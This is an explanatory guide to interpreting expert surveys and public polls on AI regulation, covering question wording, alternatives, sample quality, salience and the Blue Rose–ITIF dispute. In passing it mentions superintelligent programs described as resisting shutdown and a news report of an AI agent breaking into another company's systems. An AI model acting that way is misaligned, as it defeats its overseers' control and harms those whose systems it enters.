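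The survey shows that few of these experts thought any of the practices was a bad idea, but it shows much less about their priorities. The five most popular practices averaged between 1.8 and 1.9 on a scale with a maximum of 2, so none could score much higher than the others. If a lab has the staff for only ten of the 50 practices, the ratings give little help in choosing among the favorites. Asking each expert which five practices governments should make mandatory first would help more.

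Respondents could agree with every statement, so the ratings didn't require them to make trade-offs. They rated about 45 statements each and took a median of 11 minutes to complete the whole survey, or less than 15 seconds per statement. They had enough time to recognize a good idea but not to consider its drawbacks.

Agreement with a practice also doesn't show which version of it people want. An outside audit could be a two-week check by a firm the company picks, or an inspection by an agency that can block a release. Schuett and colleagues suspected that their abstract wording had raised agreement, but thought such wording was useful for finding principles that others could later make specific. They also noted that firmer wording might have reduced agreement with one statement, which was only that labs should "consider" a practice.

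Someone who thinks audits are sufficient and someone who wants to halt AGI development but would welcome audits in the meantime would both agree with a statement supporting audits. Respondents suggested another 50 practices that they considered missing from the list.

A split-ballot experiment with weak and strong versions of each practice would be the natural test, but there are too few experts. If 51 people are split between two wordings, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 39 percentage points or more. With all 92 invited experts, the difference would still have to be about 29 points. Researchers could instead ask every expert about both versions, in random order, and count how many accept the strong version but reject the weak one.

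### Where experts split on thresholds

The thresholds survey by Schuett and colleagues had 98 statements, all optional and also rated from −2 to 2. Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system has exceeded a threshold (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and were less opposed to leaving it to governments alone (−0.42).

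These experts disagreed with more statements than the experts in the 2023 survey did, partly because the list included competing options. They opposed a single threshold for unacceptable risk (−0.67), were neutral about two tiers (0.02) and mildly favored more than two (0.50). Unlike a list of compatible safeguards, a list of competing options shows what people would give up. It also makes acquiescence easier to spot.

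Opinions varied most on whether to define some thresholds by the computing power used in training, and almost as much on whether a capability threshold should decide if development pauses. Two of the survey's four statements about pausing concern capability thresholds, which take a company's safeguards into account. The other two concern "red lines," capabilities that are unacceptable regardless of the safeguards.

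| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds should determine whether to pause development | 0.50 |
| Companies should pause if a system exceeds a capability threshold and they can't add adequate safeguards | 0.83 |
| Red lines should determine whether to pause development | 0.93 |
| Companies should pause if a system crosses a red line | 1.27 |

Support was higher when the danger was clearer, as expected if respondents were paying attention to the condition. But the last two statements describe nearly the same policy, and their averages differ by 0.34. About 22 people stopped answering between them. Their departure alone would explain the difference only if they had averaged about −0.9 on the earlier statement, close to "somewhat disagree." The wording or the statements' position in the survey probably mattered too.

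Answers also varied by employer. Private-sector respondents averaged −0.17 on using computing power to identify systems that need further scrutiny, while everyone else averaged 0.79. The averages were 0.50 and 1.33 on telling an independent public body when a system exceeds a capability threshold. Both gaps fit the companies' interests, but the evidence is weak. The published averages are consistent with groups of 12 and 33 people, so the comparison may rest on only a dozen private-sector respondents. With 98 statements, about five differences would look significant by chance.

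The survey had no question about whether thresholds are a good idea. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that this omission may have implied they are. An expert who considers thresholds counterproductive could say so in a comment, but her ratings of how to define and enforce them would still count toward the averages.

### Recent surveys on bans, moratoriums and regulation

Pew found that experts and the public were about equally worried about too little AI regulation, but the two groups can differ sharply on specific measures. Dreksler and colleagues asked what governments should do about AI systems with subjective experience.

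| Governments should... | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ban such systems | 66% disagree | 31% agree, 41% disagree |
| Regulate them now | 41% agree, 40% disagree | 66% agree |
| Never regulate them | 78% disagree | 70% disagree |

If 78% of researchers reject "never" and only 41% support regulating now, then at least 37%, allowing for sampling error, reject "never" but don't support regulating now. Many of them may want regulation later. A survey that asked only about regulating now would have shown researchers evenly divided, and readers could easily have mistaken those who want regulation later for opponents of any regulation.

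In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), experts rated a moratorium until 2040 on creating digital minds, on a scale from 1 ("definitely bad") to 7 ("definitely good"). They were told to assume that the alternative was the status quo of no moratorium, and to ignore whether a moratorium could be enforced. The median answer was 5, and only 8 of 65 respondents considered the moratorium bad.

The instructions make a "bad" answer much easier to interpret, because respondents can't have been comparing the moratorium with a permanent ban. But they also remove objections that matter in practice, such as secret development in countries that ignore the rules, so the result measures approval of a delay that works, not support for a bill. It can't be compared directly with the 66% of researchers who opposed a ban, because the respondents, policies and answer scales all differed.

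*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports a survey, supported by the Future of Life Institute, of US national security practitioners. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, counts 111 respondents and says that they included former under secretaries and retired generals. In the survey report's foreword, a retired Air Force general and the head of the think tank that ran the survey write that the sample size was meant to keep the respondents from being "overly biased in either direction." But a larger sample does not reduce bias in who takes part.

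The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), which announced the results, reports that 93% of respondents to the cybersecurity section favored mandatory regulations to mitigate cybersecurity risks from AI. Only 42 people completed that section, so the figure represents about 39 people, or 35% of the full sample. The wording also specifies the regulations' purpose but not their requirements, which could range from reporting attacks to licensing models. This figure can't support the announcement's broader claim of a "strong consensus" that mandatory regulation is necessary.

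Comparing each person's forecast with their own limit is more informative than looking at either number alone. In this survey, 61% put the chance of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would accept for the sake of US leadership in AI, which shows that many respondents consider the present course too risky. But "at or above" includes people who gave the same figure for both, which may be common when people choose round numbers such as 5%. The comparison also doesn't show which policy respondents would prefer.

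Events may have affected the answers too. The survey opened on April 30, just after Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model, and closed on July 15, shortly before news that an AI agent had broken into another company's systems.

A forecast that a policy will be adopted is easy to mistake for support for that policy. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts predicted when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. Supporters and opponents of such a restriction could predict the same date, so these forecasts don't measure support for it.

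### Answers meant to influence policy

An expert who considers a testing law good but insufficient may call it bad, hoping that a poor result will push legislators toward a stronger law. An employee of an AI company may do the reverse and praise voluntary safeguards to prevent a law. Such answers are more worrying in expert surveys than in public polls because expert samples are smaller. Five strategic answers can move a result by about 10 points in a survey of 51 people, but only by half a point in a poll of 1,000.

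If the only answers are "support" and "oppose," rejecting a weak law is a poor tactic for an expert who wants a stricter one, because readers will count her among those who want no rules. Asking separately whether a policy is better than the status quo and whether it should be stricter removes this risk, because she can answer "worse" and "stricter." The format that best separates sincere positions therefore also makes exaggeration more tempting. In the earlier example, 25 people considered the testing law good but insufficient and 10 considered it counterproductive. If five of the 25 exaggerated by answering "worse," the counterproductive group would appear to have 15 people instead of 10.

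The 2023 survey shows how hard it is to detect strategic answers from ratings alone. Lab employees agreed with the practices more than academics did (average ratings of 1.54 and 1.16). They may have wanted to show that labs could govern themselves, but their employers also already followed several of the practices. They seemed less keen than academics on notifying governments before releasing a powerful model (0.5 against 1.5) and more keen on scrutiny by other labs (1.2 against 0.3). This fits a preference for measures that leave labs in control, but neither gap was statistically significant. The overall difference was significant only in a test that treated every rating as coming from a different person, so it is less certain than the published result suggests.

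Anonymity helps experts whose employers would dislike their answers. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that its respondents' anonymous support for regulation has not led to broad public calls for it, and fear of speaking openly could be one reason. But anonymity does not stop respondents from exaggerating to influence the headline, and it may make exaggeration easier because nobody can hold them to their answers.

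Reporting results by employer and field lets readers see whether a group with a stake in the policy is skewing the overall result. In a survey covered by Tech Brew (2025), 25% of people working in the AI industry would let companies train models on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public, while academics who study AI sided with the public. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers and found academics more skeptical of explosive growth in AI than researchers at the leading companies. A single average therefore depends on how many people from each group answer. The thresholds survey reported an average of 0.68 on the statement about computing power and scrutiny, but the average would have been about 0.3 with equal numbers of respondents from the private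 sector and elsewhere.

Detailed breakdowns can also identify people. If only one lab employee in a survey works on biosecurity, a table by employer and field reveals her answers. Researchers can avoid this by merging small groups or by publishing separate tables for employer and field.

Experts can also answer more precise questions about the status quo than most of the public can. A survey could first ask them whether a testing law would be better or worse than no law, assuming that if it fails, the present rules will stay unchanged for ten years. It could then ask the same question without that assumption, telling experts to consider how the law would affect the chances of a stricter one. An expert who changes from "better" to "worse" objects to the law because she expects it to make a stricter one less likely. An expert who wants stricter rules but answers "worse" both times must either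 have another objection, such as that the law would give false comfort, or be exaggerating.

Asking for reasons can help tell these apart. In a *Delphi study*, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see feedback from the group between rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, collected written comments alongside the ratings and published a selection without identifying anyone. Its team also had six experts think aloud while completing a draft of the survey, and revised the severity levels as a result. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) compared the written answers of 29 European experts with their ratings to understand the reasoning behind them.

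The same comparison can show when an expert who answers "worse" is exaggerating. An expert who writes that a testing law would let companies advertise unsafe systems as certified has explained how the law could do harm, while one who writes only that the tests are too easy has explained why the law is insufficient, but not why having no tests would be better. If the survey has several rounds, the researcher can ask the second expert about this in the next one.

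## Reading a published poll

Most readers first see a poll as a headline, or as one number in a campaigner's argument. They can check it in seven steps:

1. Find the full wording, including any definition or description.
2. Work out what the alternative was. What would happen if the "no" side won?
3. Mark every condition, argument and named endorser.
4. Check the answer options and the share who were not sure.
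5. Read the questions that came before.
6. Find out who paid for the poll, who ran it and who answered.
7. Write down one claim the result supports and one it doesn't.

The best place to start is the *topline*, the document where a pollster lists each question with its results. News articles often paraphrase the questions, and a paraphrase can leave out words that affected the answers. AP-NORC links to its topline and methodology under the headline of Labow's article on the September poll about the pace of AI.

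### The bill poll and the CBS poll

In September 2026, one poll found 68% support for the Sanders–Casar bill, and CBS reported nine days later that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The results are probably answers to different questions.

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill. According to Common Dreams' paraphrase, the question was whether they would support temporarily pausing advanced AI development and permanently prohibiting superintelligent programs. A voter who wants only the pause has to accept or reject both. Combining them is fair in a poll about a bill, since legislators face the same choice, but a campaigner can't cite the 68% in favor as support for the permanent ban alone.

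Common Dreams describes superintelligent programs as able to surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence much more broadly, as any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, whether or not it resists being shut down. If voters read a description like the one in Common Dreams, they were judging a narrower ban than the one in the bill.

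A headline like the one from CBS News could come from at least two kinds of question. A pollster could offer a single list, such as "speed up," "keep the same pace," "slow down" and "stop," and find that "slow down" is the most popular answer. Or she could ask separately whether companies should slow down and whether they should stop, and find that most people say yes to slowing down and no to stopping. Only the second result would show that most people reject a stop, because someone who prefers slowing down but would accept a stop would choose "slow down" from the list but say yes to both separate questions.

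The alternatives also differ. A voter who opposed the bill was presumably choosing to keep the present rules, while the CBS headline compares stopping with slowing. A ban can win a majority against weak rules and still lose to a moderate option, as in the AI Policy Institute's June survey.

The bill's pause ends once a federal regulator has set safety rules, but its ban on superintelligence is unconditional. A reader should check whether voters learned of that difference and whether they read any objections. The poll's wording could also have come from the sponsors' announcement, in which Sen. Bernie Sanders's office wrote of "AI oligarchs" and machines that humans cannot control.

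Sanders is a well-known figure on the left, so naming him would probably have divided the parties. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans. The small gap suggests that the question did not name him, or that his name mattered little. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll from later that month, only 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. If the two samples are comparable, at least a third of Republicans supported the bill without considering the risks very serious. They may think a moderate risk justifies the bill, or they may have given little thought to what it would stop.

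Only 7% of voters took neither side on the bill, although its sponsors had announced it six days before the results came out. Few voters could have known the bill well, so the 68% mostly measures reactions to the pollster's description. The order of the questions matters too. CBS also asked about AI's effects on science and jobs, and whether AI models might harm people by acting on their own. Asking about harm first could have made slowing down more popular.

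The two polls also covered different people. Data for Progress surveyed likely voters, while CBS reported on Americans in general. For its AI poll in May, CBS News/YouGov (2026) surveyed 2,064 adults. News may also have affected the responses. An Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly warned about extinction the day before Data for Progress released its results, so CBS's respondents had more time to hear about the warning.

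Someone can, without contradiction, want to slow AI development overall and ban one especially dangerous kind of AI. If most adults prefer slowing to stopping, and adults have roughly the same views as likely voters, at least 18% must both prefer slowing and support the bill. The polls would conflict only if most people rejected the bill's pause and ban when asked about them directly. A pollster could find out whether the bill is people's first choice by asking the same respondents to compare it with the current rules and with a law that slows development without stopping it.

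### "Oppose" and "careful"

In late September 2026, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters and found that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI. The firm defined this for respondents as AI more intelligent than people in almost every area, such as science, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over such a system.

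People can oppose an activity without supporting a law against it, as the experiments with "forbid" and "allow" showed. The 58% may include people who want a permanent ban, people who want companies to wait for proof of safety, people who would rather have a government build the technology, and people who dislike the idea but do not want the law involved.

In the 2025 survey that the same firm ran for the Future of Life Institute, 64% said that superhuman AI should never be developed or should wait until someone shows it is safe. The 58% does not mean that opposition has fallen. The 2025 question offered waiting as an answer, while in 2026 people who would accept a safe superintelligence had to decide whether that made them supporters or opponents. The 2025 survey also covered all adults, not only registered voters.

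In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 80% of voters preferred a careful approach to developing AI, to manage potential risks to the United States, and 20% preferred rapid advancement, to stay ahead of countries like China. Because each answer includes a reason, a voter who wants careful development but is worried about China has to decide whether the approach or the reason matters more.

"Careful" also became "slow" in the headline of Balara (2025), *Voters say go slow on AI development*. The words are not equivalent, since a company can develop AI quickly and still test it thoroughly. *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) reports another Fox News poll, released early the next year, in which six in ten voters said the use of AI was moving too quickly and one in three said the pace was about right. If opinion did not change between the two polls, at least 13% of voters both wanted a careful approach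 and were content with the pace.

The 80% does not measure demand for regulation either. In the December poll, 28% thought the tech industry should oversee AI, and about 11% thought nobody should regulate it. These groups total about 39% of voters, so at least 19% of voters wanted careful development without government oversight.

Voters who chose careful development could want anything from today's rules to a permanent ban. A legislator can still use the question to learn whether voters think the race with China justifies taking risks. Most voters think it does not, at least when the question gives no details of what the United States might lose.

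Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a similar choice. In that poll, 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, and 23% wanted speed even if it led to mistakes. The answers in both polls add up to 100%, so respondents probably had no "not sure" option, or the pollsters left those answers out. By contrast, Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 59% favored strict regulation because of AI's risks, 25% favored minimal regulation to promote innovation, and 16% chose neither. Leaving out that 16% would raise support for strict regulation to 70%, much closer to the results of the other two polls.

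| Poll | A fair summary | A claim it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | Most likely voters support the bill as the pollster described it | Most prefer it to a milder law |
| CBS News | Americans would rather slow AI development than stop it | Americans oppose a ban on superintelligence |
| Bryson Gillette, 2026 | Most registered voters don't want companies to build superintelligence | Most want a permanent ban |
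| Fox News, December 2025 | Most voters put managing risks ahead of a race with China | 80% want slower development or stricter laws |

### Who answered

Researchers select the members of a *probability panel* at random, for example from a list of home addresses. People sign themselves up for an *opt-in panel*, often for a reward. Annenberg's surveys of AI opinion and AP-NORC's polls use probability panels. Fox News drew its December sample at random from a national voter file and interviewed 746 people by phone and 255 online. YouGov (2026) selects respondents from its own opt-in panel and weights the answers to match the population.

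Anyone can join an opt-in panel, including people who only want the reward. In Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?*, Courtney Kennedy describes bogus respondents, who make no effort to answer truthfully and finish as fast as possible. They tend to choose positive answers such as "yes" and "approve," and news organizations have retracted stories because of their answers.

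AI makes this kind of fraud easier. Kennedy imagines someone running five AI accounts that each take 200 surveys a day at $1 per survey, which would earn $30,000 a month. Members of Pew's panel can't open extra accounts, and they take fewer than two surveys a month for an average of $11 each, so having an AI answer them would earn at most about $22 a month. The motive for fraud is therefore much stronger on an opt-in panel, but these sums don't measure how many answers there are fake.

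For a result like 68% support, bogus respondents are a minor problem. Suppose Data for Progress used an opt-in panel and that 5% of its respondents said "support" to everything. Support among the remaining respondents would then be about 66%. For the bill to have only 50% support among genuine respondents, 36% of the sample would have to be bogus.

As with acquiescence, the distortion is much larger for small groups, such as people who think a policy is counterproductive. Asking an open-ended "Why?" is less useful on an opt-in panel than it used to be, because a language model can write a believable reason for any answer.

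In Pew's comparison of the two methods, Kennedy says that opt-in and probability polls can give similar results for all adults, but that opt-in polls have produced false results for young adults and for rare behaviors and beliefs. In polls on whether AI is moving too fast, the two methods gave similar averages for all adults. Three polls that used web or opt-in panels found 57%, 65% and 71%, an average of 64%. The two that used probability panels, from Pew and AP-NORC, found 63% and 64%. The web and opt-in results vary much more, perhaps because their questions did.

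Results for young people deserve more suspicion. Blue Rose Research, which used web panels, found people aged 18 to 34 slightly more optimistic about AI than people over 65. In the Fox News poll, voters under 30 were more likely than the oldest voters to choose the careful approach. The questions differed, so both results may be right. But bogus respondents who choose positive answers and claim to be young would also make young people look optimistic.

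A probability panel does not guarantee good results. Kennedy notes that some recent election polls with probability samples were far off because the pollsters had weighted them badly. Readers can check the weighting if the pollster describes it. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026), for example, lists age, gender, region, race, education and 2024 presidential vote. The AI Policy Institute also weighted its June respondents by whether they passed attention checks.

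Readers now also have to check that a poll's respondents were people. In *silicon sampling*, a company asks an AI model what the public would say. According to Kennedy, studies have found that these estimates reflect stereotypes of groups, represent Republicans less well than Democrats, and understate how much people disagree. Such a poll would be especially bad at finding the minority of supporters of regulation who reject a particular bill.

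### How much the answer matters to people

A person can support a policy and never think about it again. *Salience* is how much an issue matters to someone compared with other issues, and a support-or-oppose question does not measure it.

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. In the poll, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction likely but didn't put AI in their top two.

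That leaves about 2% of voters, or 60 people in the sample, who thought extinction likely and also named AI as a top issue. They make up roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely, though because of rounding the share could be anywhere from 4% to 11%. Among everyone else, 5% or 6% named AI as a top issue. Believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have made surprisingly little difference to voters' priorities.

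Saying that voters "don't care" overstates the result. Each voter could name only two issues, so a third choice counted the same as a last one. On a list of 20 issues, an average of 10% of voters would name each issue even if everyone cared about all of them. People also may not have meant that extinction would come soon, and someone who expects it in 200 years has good reason to worry about rent first.

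Questions that let people rate AI on its own give the opposite impression. In a Fox News poll from May, 77% called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Ortutay and Sanders found that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. Neither question made respondents choose between AI and other priorities. Ratings like these show that few people dismiss the issue, though few put it first when asked to rank it against others.

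Poll results about extinction also depend on the question. In a poll from the same week as The Argument's, YouGov found that 22% agreed that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds superintelligence. Someone who thinks AI will probably cause extinction could still disagree with that statement because she thinks some superintelligence would be safe. People can also be concerned about extinction even if they think it is unlikely. In September, 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

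Salience can change what a result means for a legislator. Suppose 5% of the bill's supporters and 20% of its opponents would vote against a candidate who disagreed with them about it. With 68% in favor and 25% opposed, a candidate who backs the bill risks losing 5% of the electorate, while one who rejects it risks losing 3.4%, so backing the bill would lose more votes even though most people support it. A pollster can test for this by asking whether respondents would vote against a candidate over the issue.

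Opinions that matter little to people may also be easier to change. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's polling, expects AI's dangers to stay theoretical for voters until they see the effects in their own lives, and compares AI with abortion. Polls before the end of *Roe v. Wade* did not show how badly the decision would hurt Republicans. Similarly, a poll on an AI pause taken before a disaster may be a poor guide to opinion after one.

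### The dispute over the Blue Rose survey

Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests political messages for Democrats, published slides in 2026 about AI and the cost of living. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that promotes technology, accused the firm of misleading the public. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* makes four main charges, and readers can check each against the slides.

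ITIF's first charge is that Blue Rose forced people into a false choice between workers and tech companies. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* gives the wording, which it put to 6,594 people in March. They chose the government's more important priority:

| | Help for workers | Incentives for tech companies |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | New jobs and basic benefits for people who lose their jobs to AI | American leadership in developing AI |
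| Stated cost | Limits on tech companies' profits from AI | Companies profit "while eliminating jobs in the US" |
| Result | 58% | 20% |

The other 22% were not sure. ITIF is right that this wording favors workers, since most respondents would lose nothing directly from limits on profits but might lose their own jobs. ITIF also objects that technology raises living standards in general, so the two goals need not conflict. But it quotes the second option without its stated purpose, that America "outcompetes the rest of the world in developing AI." This was the best argument for that option, and omitting it makes the question look more biased than it was.

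The charge applies better to another question, in which Blue Rose asked how the government should pay for a program to protect workers, if it had one. The choices were a tax on the companies that profit most from AI (49%), a tax on fortunes above $50 million (27%) and "not sure" (25%). Respondents who preferred another way to pay could not choose it. Yet the slide's title presents the result as voters' view that those who benefit from AI should pay.

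The slides don't support the second charge, that Blue Rose primed its respondents by telling them that the economy was rigged for the elite. The phrases that ITIF quotes come from Blue Rose's summary for readers. The question also offered the opposite view, that things in America are mostly fair for everyone. Respondents chose "rigged" by 64% to 26%. Blue Rose asked this question in December 2025, in a different survey from the March questions about AI and jobs. The slides don't show the order of questions within each survey, so earlier questions may still have influenced some answers.

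ITIF also accuses Blue Rose of leading with the 69% who thought AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful, and burying a balanced result in which 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic about the future development of AI. Both results are on the same slide, whose title begins "Americans aren't wholly anti-AI." ITIF does not mention a third result on that slide, in which 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic about AI's long-term impact on society as a whole.

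Optimism was 26 points lower in that version, while pessimism hardly changed. The answer options may be one reason. In the first version, at most 15% were neither optimistic nor pessimistic. In the second, 29% were not sure and another 14% must have given an answer that the slide doesn't list, such as a neutral one. Many of the optimists in the first version may therefore have had only a mild preference. ITIF treated the first version's 44% optimism as the public's real opinion, but the second version's 18% is equally defensible.

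ITIF missed a weakness in the summary, where Blue Rose writes that 57% of Americans say the world is moving too fast for them to keep up. The only matching result in the slides is the 57% who said that AI is moving too fast. If that is the source, Blue Rose reported an opinion about a technology as a feeling of being left behind.

Finally, ITIF objects to an advertisement that opens with a projection that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. ITIF says the figure has no credible basis, and correctly notes that Blue Rose was measuring how well such messages win votes for Democrats. The script is one example from experiments with more than 1,000 videos. Such experiments can show that a message works even if it is false. The advertisement would bias answers to the opinion questions only if people saw it first, and nothing in the slides indicates that they did.

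ITIF, which has a position of its own, calls the survey "anti-technology, anti-business" propaganda and says pollsters should have asked about the "frankly poor job" that governments do in helping displaced workers find new work. Putting that phrase in a question would be as leading as anything in Blue Rose's survey. It would be better for the two organizations to write the question about workers together, or for each to write a version and test both on random halves of one sample.

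### Reporting a range

A writer with several polls on the same subject can report the range of results instead of choosing one. The first step is to separate questions about different things. For example, a range of results on whether AI is moving too fast should not include results on a ban.

In six polls from 2026, the share of respondents who said the pace of AI was too fast was 57% (Blue Rose), 60% (Fox News), 63% (Pew Research Center), 64% (AP-NORC), and 65% and 71% (both YouGov). The 71% figure comes from Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). YouGov's two results differ by 6 points, although it ran the polls within a few weeks of each other.

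The standard deviation of the results shows how far a typical poll is from the average:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\sum (p_i - \bar{p})^2}{k-1}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the result of each poll, $\bar{p}$ is their average, and $k$ is the number of polls. The average is 63.3%, and $s$ is about 4.8 points. For simple random samples of 1,000 people, sampling error alone would give about 1.5 points, so the polls vary about three times as much as sampling error would explain. The usual 95% range is about two standard deviations either side of the average, so the result of a seventh poll with another wording would probably fall between 54% and 73%. This range may be too narrow because it is based on only six polls.

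A reader learns more from results that hold across polls than from the average, because organizations that want a particular result can move the average by paying for more polls. In all six polls, a majority said that AI was moving too fast.

Polls on superintelligence ask about different policies, so a writer should give the wording with each number instead of calculating a standard deviation. A short report could read:

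In four polls between fall 2025 and fall 2026, 58% to 69% of American adults or voters opposed building superintelligence or supported prohibiting it, in some cases only until it is shown to be safe. In the one poll that offered "never" as a separate answer, 30% chose it. When another poll offered voters safety rules as an alternative to a ban on more powerful AI, 21% chose the ban. None of the four asked opponents of a prohibition whether they found it too strict or too weak.

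If an editor has room for only one number, the writer should choose the poll whose alternatives are closest to the decision legislators face. For a final vote on the Sanders–Casar bill, that is a poll comparing the bill with the present rules. If legislators are still deciding between the bill and a weaker one, it is a poll that offers both.
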